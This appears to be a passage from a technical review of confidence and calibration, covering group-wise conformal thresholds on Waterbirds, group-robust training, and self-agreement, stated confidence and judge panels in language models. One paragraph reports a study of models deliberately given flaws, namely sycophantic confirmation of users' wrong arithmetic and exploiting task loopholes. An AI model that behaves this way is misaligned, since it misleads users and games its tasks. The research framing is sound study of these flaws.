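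With CLIP and an ordinary last layer, the lists contained the true label for 89% of all test photographs but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. The overall figure was close to the target, so a developer who checked only that figure would have found nothing wrong.

A short formula shows how so large a failure can stay hidden. If π is the worst group's share of the cases and a single threshold gives exactly the target coverage overall, then

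target − *C*<sub>worst</sub> = (1 − π) × (*C*<sub>others</sub> − *C*<sub>worst</sub>)

Here *C* is the coverage of the worst group or of all the others together. With a target of 90%, a worst-group coverage of 51% and π = 0.025, the left side is 39 points. The difference in the last bracket is then 39/0.975 = 40 points, so the others have a coverage of 91%. Because the others make up 97.5% of the photographs, their one point above the target offsets the worst group's 39 points below it. Even if every list for a waterbird on land were wrong, the others would need a coverage of only 92.3% to meet the target. If a group made up half of the photographs, its coverage couldn't fall below 80%, because the coverage of the other half can't exceed 100%.

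Octadion and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold, computed from that group's calibration photographs. A new photograph's group depends on its true label, which is unknown, but its background is known. For a bird on land, the method therefore compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. The table shows the worst group's coverage on Waterbirds with an ordinary last layer. Both columns use the same networks and scores.

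| Network | One shared threshold | A threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% |

The figures on the right stay below 90% mainly because each is the lowest of four noisy measurements. Across all the experiments with separate thresholds, the groups' average coverage was 90.2%. In a simulation with groups of the same size, a method that was exactly right had a worst-group figure of about 87% on Waterbirds.

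The worst group's coverage varied by up to 36 points across training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Octadion and colleagues conclude that developers who need reliable lists for the worst group should start with the thresholds. That is sound advice, but the comparison is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. As the researchers acknowledge, separate thresholds are designed to target 90% coverage for each group. With CLIP on Waterbirds, the training method with the best worst-group coverage reached 86.1% with a shared threshold, slightly more than the 85.4% an ordinary classifier reached with separate thresholds.

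The study has several other limits:

- Separate thresholds require group labels for the calibration photographs, and someone or something has to identify the background of each new photograph.
- Most of the experiments refitted only the last layer of a fixed network. The researchers retrained a whole network only for the ResNet-50, where the pattern was the same.
- The ResNet-50 classifiers were weak. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.0%, compared with a published figure of 72.6%, so a better classifier might have had a smaller shortfall to begin with.
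- The researchers excluded 33 of 200 runs because worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum they had set beforehand. Putting the excluded methods back raised the largest difference between training methods under separate thresholds only from 2.4 to 2.7 points.
- They had predicted that separate thresholds would bring every training method within two points of 90%. This happened in one of the eight combinations of network and collection, and in none once they restored the excluded runs.
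- They varied how often each background appeared with each bird, but not what the photographs within a group looked like. A threshold fitted to waterbirds in forests might not work for waterbirds in a car park.

Shortfalls are often much smaller than 39 points. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, confidence exceeded accuracy most for Hispanic college graduates. A standard conformal method still had 88.7% coverage for this subgroup, though this was one of the three largest shortfalls.

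### Showing the doubt and correcting the answer

Separate thresholds leave the classifier's scores unchanged. If it scores "landbird" above "waterbird" for a duck in a forest, it will still do so, but the list is more likely to include "waterbird" too. With CLIP, the average list for a waterbird on land grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since there are only two labels, at least 28% of those lists must have contained both. A list with both labels reflects the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide what the bird is.

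Longer lists can also create a new inequality between groups. Octadion and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions with the help of such lists. Equalizing coverage led to a larger difference in outcomes between groups than any other rule tested, because some groups got longer and less useful lists.

Retraining tries to correct the answer itself. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the photographs contributes only 1% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the paper that presented Waterbirds, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

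minimize, over the network's weights, the largest of *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, …, *L<sub>k</sub>*

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the average loss on group *i*. In practice, training keeps increasing the influence of groups with high loss. It also needs a strong penalty on large weights or a similar restraint, because a large network can otherwise memorize every training photograph, which brings all the losses close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve.

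A method that takes less computation keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, using a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. This works when the features already contain the necessary information. *HSFM* (2026) bases its own method on the idea that failures often come from the decision rule applied to the features, rather than from a lack of useful information in them. In the earlier wolf example, the network would have a usable shape feature, but its last layer would give snow too much weight. Snow doesn't predict the label in the balanced photographs, so retraining on them should reduce that weight.

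*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 74.9% for ordinary training, 91.4% for group DRO and 92.9% for balanced last-layer retraining. On CelebA, the figures are 46.9%, 88.9% and 88.3%, in the same order.

These gains come with some loss of accuracy elsewhere. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds for group DRO, compared with about 97% for ordinary training. In a large benchmark, *Change is Hard* (2023) also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the predictions for their least reliable label were wrong.

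Training a classifier to make fewer mistakes on its worst group can also improve its confidence scores. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment with group DRO, which trains a model only to reduce its loss on the worst group, raising the confidence threshold consistently improved accuracy on that group. Group DRO also made the distribution of confidence in right and wrong answers much more similar across groups, though small differences remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

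Neither repair is safe if the makeup of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several training methods after changing the mix of bird species within the smallest group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the methods, even though the group names stayed the same.

### When nobody has labeled the groups

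All of these methods seem to require someone who already knows that backgrounds matter, and that person could simply collect more photographs of huskies on snow. Spurious features that nobody has thought of are harder to handle, and researchers have developed ways to infer the groups from the training data when this happens.

Many of these methods use a first classifier's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the photographs the first got wrong. If the first classifier relies on backgrounds, most of its mistakes will be on birds against the unusual background. Qiao and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy for JTT of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above the results of ordinary training but below those of methods that use more group labels.

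The mistakes are an imperfect guide to which photographs belong to rare groups. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports that JTT groups many photographs from rare groups with the common ones, and proposes finding the groups earlier in training. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) finds that the approach works best when the spurious feature is a strong predictor. If only 60% or 70% of the birds appear on their usual background, a classifier can misclassify a photograph for many reasons unrelated to the background.

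Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, instead average the network's features over all photographs with the same label, then score each photograph by how much closer it is to its own label's average than to the other label's. A waterbird on land should score low. They split the photographs at the median score and penalize the network for relying on features that predict the label differently in the two halves. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across the benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

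But these methods still use some group labels. Wang and colleagues train the features without them, then use a labeled validation set to refit the last layer and choose the best version of the network. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024) note in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* that their own method and its main rivals all use group labels to choose training settings. These methods reduce the amount of labeling, but someone must still know which feature to label.

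A few methods use no group labels. One, called SELF, retrains a model's last layer on examples where two versions of the model disagree. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, slightly above balanced retraining, but 83.9% on CelebA, more than four points below balanced retraining. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports results competitive with balanced retraining.

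Waterbirds probably makes the problem look easier than it is. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels and 89.3% without them, but notes that the second result likely benefits from a validation set with fairly balanced groups. A developer who has such a set already has many photographs of birds on the unusual background, even if nobody has marked them as such. The same paper found that about 60 reference photographs were enough for 89.8%, so labeling takes little work once someone knows what to label.

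*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods under harder conditions, with little data and a spurious correlation just as strong in the validation set as in training. The rare groups had so few examples that the researchers couldn't reliably choose settings or compare versions of a model. SpRAy, the tool that sorts heat maps into clusters, had trouble finding the groups when the features were complex or the rare groups very small. The most consistent method needs no group labels and adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the spurious feature and the label.

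Conformal prediction has a similar problem. Octadion and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each photograph's background from the network's features, and used its predictions in place of the true groups. The worst group's coverage stayed within two points of its coverage with the true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of network, collection and training method. With this method, nobody has to label the background of every new photograph, but the small classifier was trained on photographs whose backgrounds were already labeled.

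Mitchell and colleagues cite a proof that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about the data. They assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, so they train one network in the ordinary way and a second to rely on different features from the first. If the first network had learned to recognize the birds, this training would push the second toward the background.

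## Agreement between a model's own answers as a measure of confidence

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a language model can give different answers to the same question, and many developers use how much those answers agree as a confidence score. This score measures the model's internal consistency. How well it tracks accuracy depends on the model's training and on why its answers agree.

### Three confidence scores for a language model

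A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A token's probability is a confidence score for that token, but users want a score for the whole answer, which can be worded in different ways. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens.

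Three scores are in common use for whole answers:

- Self-agreement is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to its answer being true. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True" or "yes".
- Stated confidence is a number the model writes on request, such as "95%".

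Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, trace P(True) to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that P(True) was related to accuracy in sufficiently large models. They trace the use of self-agreement to a 2022 method that has a model work through a problem several times and keeps the most common answer. The idea is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while mistakes lead to different ones.

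All three scores come from the same weights as the answer, so premise 1 applies to them as well. Each also has a practical drawback. Self-agreement from 20 answers takes 20 times as much compute as one answer. P(True) requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide, so some studies ask for a number in a second request instead. Stated confidence takes little compute and works with any chatbot, but the number is text like any other output, and a model can learn to write "95%" after almost everything.

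Self-agreement also depends on a setting called temperature, the same *T* that divides the logits in temperature scaling. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 30%, where each is a single token. At a temperature of 1, about 70% of its answers will be "Canberra". That share rises to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and to almost 100% near zero. The model's most likely answer is the same at each of these temperatures, so a self-agreement of 0.9 means little unless the temperature is known.

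### Why agreement can match accuracy

Developers first train a language model with cross-entropy loss to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a chatbot.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are often well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even though they weren't trained to be. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's answer as the model's answer, and the share of the 50 answers in that group as its confidence score. If a model is well calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where the score is 0.7.

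Their explanation extends the result that a classifier is calibrated when no simple adjustment of its scores can lower its loss. Suppose that on some questions a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Making every wording of that answer slightly less likely would lower the cross-entropy loss. If this adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during long training.

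A language model can make this adjustment only through its next-token probabilities, starting with the first token. To lower the chance of every "Paris" answer by the right amount, the network has to compute, before writing anything, how likely it is to give that answer. It doesn't need to compute whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a model to be calibrated when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

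They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. The other steps have weaker support. They prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the network already computes how likely each answer is, but they assume that training finds adjustments that are easy to learn.

The experiments fit the theory well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models weren't noticeably better calibrated than less accurate ones.

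They also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on for each of several base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Developers could use this check to judge where self-agreement is likely to be trustworthy before they have any questions labeled with correct answers.

In base models, agreement between a model's own answers measures its consistency and also gives a fair estimate of its accuracy, so the critics' contrast between the two doesn't hold. But agreement matches accuracy only on average, over questions like those in the training data, as was true of confidence scores for image classifiers. Also, few people use base models directly.

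### What reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning change

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward, for instance because they are correct or because people prefer them. Suppose the best available evidence gives one answer to a question a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the answers 70% and 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes self-agreement toward 100%, but accuracy on such questions reaches only 70%. Training a classifier on a loss that isn't proper has the same effect.

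Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their self-agreement was too high. In one comparison, a base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation training uses cross-entropy, which is a proper loss, while the preference training method doesn't use a proper loss.

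Step-by-step reasoning causes a different problem. When a model works through a mathematics problem in writing, its final answer depends on calculations it hasn't done yet, so it can't predict the distribution of its answers at the start. The mechanism for calibration then stops working, and the model can be underconfident or overconfident. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many attempts gave various wrong answers. If 60% of attempts give the most common answer, a confidence score of 0.6 is therefore far too low. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

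Today's chatbots generally combine reward-based training with step-by-step reasoning. The theory gives no reason to expect agreement between their own answers to be calibrated, but it doesn't rule this out, so researchers have to measure the calibration.

### Disagreement between separately trained classifiers

An image classifier always gives the same photograph the same label, but two copies trained separately can disagree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same photographs, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the photographs. They counted how often the two networks gave different labels to new photographs. The rate of disagreement was close to the error rate, so they could estimate accuracy without knowing the new photographs' true labels.

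This is surprising because the error rate and the disagreement rate could be very different. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of photographs, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same photograph. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a developer who saw 10% disagreement would expect an error rate of 10% to 13%.

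Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all the networks that training could produce is calibrated. Suppose 80% of these networks label a certain kind of photograph "wolf" and 20% label it "husky". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of such photographs show wolves. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The probability that a randomly chosen network is wrong is also 32%, because it can label a husky "wolf" (0.8 × 0.2) or a wolf "husky" (0.2 × 0.8).

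If only half of those photographs show wolves, the networks still disagree 32% of the time, but each is wrong 50% of the time. If every network has learned to use snow as a sign of a wolf, they may all label huskies on snow as wolves, with zero disagreement and a 100% error rate on those photographs.

The equality held approximately under some distribution shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks first trained on ImageNet, the equality failed when they were then trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

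Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a developer would most want an estimate of the error rate. Checking calibration on new data also requires true labels, which the disagreement method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Answers that agree and are wrong

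Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) tested self-agreement on 265,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each sampled 50 answers to every question assigned to them. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four answer options.

Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and both sets of questions, but the relationship was weak. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed. The most common answer was right on 52% of those questions, compared with about 35% of the questions with less agreement. Agreement therefore gives some information about accuracy, but far too little to justify accepting answers automatically.

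The model is now old, so Ding also ran a small check on three newer Claude models from Anthropic, using 48 of the science questions and ten answers to each. The table compares the results. The last column gives the rank correlation between agreement and correctness, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

| Model | Most common answer right | Wrong when at least 80% agree | Correlation of agreement with correctness |
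|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52% | 36% | 0.35 |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 36% | 0.44 |

In both families, the larger model agreed with itself more than the next smaller one, but was no more accurate and had a weaker link between agreement and correctness. The Claude results come from few questions, and Ding couldn't control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. The accuracies are also low for models of this generation. Part of the reason may be errors in the answer key, which make right answers look like confident errors. On one question with a listed answer of B, gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D.

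Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options, gpt-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and gpt-4.1-mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. If a model favors certain positions, repeating the question with the options in the same order will produce agreement for that reason alone. Varying the order would expose this error with little extra effort.

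Agreement looks like a better measure of confidence with newer models on easier questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They measured agreement across altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options, which is a harder test than repeating the same question. The table regroups their counts, split at 0.8 on their consistency scale.

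| Consistency | Cases | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that 60% of all the errors were in the consistent group, which matters to anyone who accepts consistent answers without checking them. But that group also contained 90% of the cases. Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong, so low agreement was a useful warning. Accepting only consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

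In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so drawing more answers or requiring more agreement can't remove those errors.

The difference between 48% and 5.8% comes largely from the difficulty of the questions. Ding's models were right about half the time overall, and Zhang and colleagues' models about 91% of the time. So a self-agreement of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of being right. To estimate that chance in their own field, users need some questions from it with known answers.

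### Surnames in place of snow

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave language models a misleading clue that worked like the snow in the wolf photographs. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to some of these facts, as names ending in "-kov" are linked to Russian birthplaces. The strength of the link, ρ, was the probability that the surname determined the fact. Otherwise, the researchers drew the fact at random.

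The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of the people, with 50 different wordings for each person, and added questions and answers about half of them. The descriptions left out the other 10,000 people. The researchers then tried to detect made-up answers with several methods, including the probabilities the model gave its own words and a probe that used its internal features. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most of them failed when it was 0.9.

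Suppose the surname Petkov is associated with the city of Varna and ρ is 0.9. A model that has learned the link will name Varna nearly every time someone asks where an unfamiliar Petkov was born, and its self-agreement will be about 0.9. Its answers will be right about 90% of the time, so the score is calibrated on these invented people. The Petkovs born elsewhere correspond to the huskies on snow, because the model gives the same confident answer for them as for the rest.

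Wang and colleagues also tried a common remedy, training the models to answer "I don't know" about people they hadn't read about. As ρ increased, the models refused less often when asked about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about the same problem in a much simpler kind of model. In one region of the inputs, the label follows a pattern 99% of the time, and elsewhere it is random. Under technical conditions, a model that fits its training data and still generalizes will become about 99% confident throughout the patterned region, including for inputs it has never seen. A confidence threshold therefore can't separate remembered facts from guesses in that region. The theorem doesn't show that the score is wrong on average, since 99% is the correct probability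 there.

To look for the effect in real models, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and collected ten answers to each question. Nobody knows the strength of every misleading link in these models' training data, so the researchers instead measured how often the names in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. They then sorted the questions into five groups by this measure.

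Both self-agreement and stated confidence rose with the overlap between the names. In the two smaller models, the methods for detecting wrong answers became steadily less reliable as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. Overlap is an imperfect measure because two names can share many articles due to a true fact, which would justify higher confidence. The decline in detection is better evidence of a problem because it reflects how well the scores separate right from wrong answers within each group.

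If misleading links make a model's answers agree, we shouldn't expect training it to agree with itself more to help. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models with deliberately introduced flaws. In one group, mentions of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews predicted the rating during training but had the opposite relationship to it in the test. Seven methods that reward different forms of self-consistency had little overall effect on this flaw. They often worsened another flaw, a tendency to confirm a user's wrong arithmetic, and reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. They usually reduced the tendency to exploit loopholes in a task. Africa and Mani suggest that such training removes behavior that varies between attempts and strengthens behavior that is already stable.

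### Agreement between different models

A user might hope that a second company's model has learned different mistakes. Companies often rely on the same assumption when they use a panel of language models as judges to grade another model's answers and accept the majority's verdict. If nine judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

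*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other. The panel carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and its majority vote was not meaningfully better than the best single judge. By a common formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of about 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to a little over two independent votes, and a tenth would add almost nothing.

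Ding found signs of shared mistakes in the science questions. Of the 14 questions that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The excess was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 matched gpt-4.1 on six of 12 questions, which could still be chance.

In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 consistent errors on the same items, compared with 45 expected if their errors were independent. Part of the excess must come from some questions being hard for every model, since two models will fail on these together even if they share no misconception. Faulty answer keys also produce shared errors. The matching wrong options in Ding's data are more direct evidence of shared misconceptions, but there are few of them, and faulty keys could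 explain some.

Agreement between companies' models is therefore worth more than nothing and much less than a count of the votes suggests.

### Stated confidence compared with agreement

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a case in which stated confidence worked much better than agreement, despite chatbots' reputation for claiming high confidence whatever they say. The legal chatbots fit that reputation, with average ratings that stayed near 9 out of 10. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and dropped one with a disputed answer. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is a coin toss and 100% is a perfect ranking.

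| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| P(True), requested as a number afterward | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three further answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |

The models' stated confidence was also close to their accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.9% for DeepSeek Flash and 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is clear evidence that a model's stated confidence can be informative.

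The sample is very small, however. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, so a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably. Agreement was also at a disadvantage because it can take only four values with three further answers. More answers wouldn't have fully solved the problem, since all three further answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

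Meyer and colleagues also found that rewording the request for a confidence score, while keeping the answer the same, moved between 4% and 9% of the scores across a threshold of 0.8. When they checked the marking by hand, they found seven correct answers marked as wrong. There were so few real errors that these seven would have made both models look considerably more overconfident than they were.

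A comparison on medical images favors agreement. Han, Shin and colleagues gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society and drew 20 answers to each (*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, June 2026). They also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of answers giving an option by the average confidence stated with those answers. If 12 of 20 answers give the same option with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The table again shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

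| Model | Accuracy, most common answer | Stated confidence, first answer | Self-agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 60% | 58% | 63% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models, stated confidence was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy, while agreement was fairly good. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence was slightly better than agreement. Only the combined score had a statistically significant relationship to accuracy in all four models, but its advantage over agreement was small, and the margins of error overlap.

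The combined score also had a lower ECE than self-agreement, for instance 9.8% compared with 20.6% for GPT-5. Some of that improvement comes from multiplying two numbers below 1, which makes the combined score lower than either of its parts. This helps when both parts are too high, but it would worsen calibration for a model whose self-agreement was too low, as with the base models on grade-school mathematics.

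Ding compared all three scores on 50 of the science questions and found that none was clearly best. The correlations with correctness were 0.31 for self-agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with wide margins of error. These studies show that a score that works well for one model can fail for another, so a developer has to test it on the model in question. The studies used different models, questions and numbers of answers, so they don't establish which score is best in general.

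Self-agreement can still save money when it doesn't reliably show whether an answer is correct. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as the answers clearly agreed would have used 60% fewer samples, with the same number of errors in the final answers. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model, gpt-4.1, gave worse results than using gpt-4.1-mini for every question.

### Models from the second half of 2026

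Stated confidence matches accuracy more closely in some recent models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. Among those tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. Both still made some errors with high confidence.

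*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar change on a task of guessing the age of a text's author. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 86% confidence and was right 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Newer models don't always show this improvement. DeepSeek V4, also new, was among the most confident models in every version of the test and the least accurate in one of them.

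Good calibration on two tasks didn't carry over to others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models worked as agents to answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, though the models were right far less often than such scores imply. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 as unsuitable, mostly because someone had already solved them. The average stated chance for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine (10.3%).

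The estimates still contained some information. A conjecture the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. It solved three of the eight conjectures with estimates in the 80s and two of the 42 with estimates in the 50s. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide what to try first, but would be badly misled by taking them as probabilities.

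The gap is probably larger because the model picked problems to which it had given high estimates. If those estimates are partly random, the list will include many problems it overrated and leave out the ones it underrated. Predicting whether hours of future work will succeed is also harder than judging a finished answer. Neither explanation comes close to making 61.7% a good estimate.

Nobody seems to have published comparable calibration figures for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that reported benchmark results should routinely include such figures.

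*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how often the newest models repeat their errors. It tested 18 models, including Gemini 4, on simple tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. Each model attempted each variant four times, and the main measure was whether it got all 16 attempts right. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but got all 16 right for an average of 85.8% of the groups.

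If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, all 16 would succeed for about 61% of the groups. If the same 3% of groups always failed and the rest never did, the figure would be 97%. The actual result lies between the two, so some errors recur and others don't. Asking the model again would expose the errors that vary between attempts, but not a miscount that it repeats every time.
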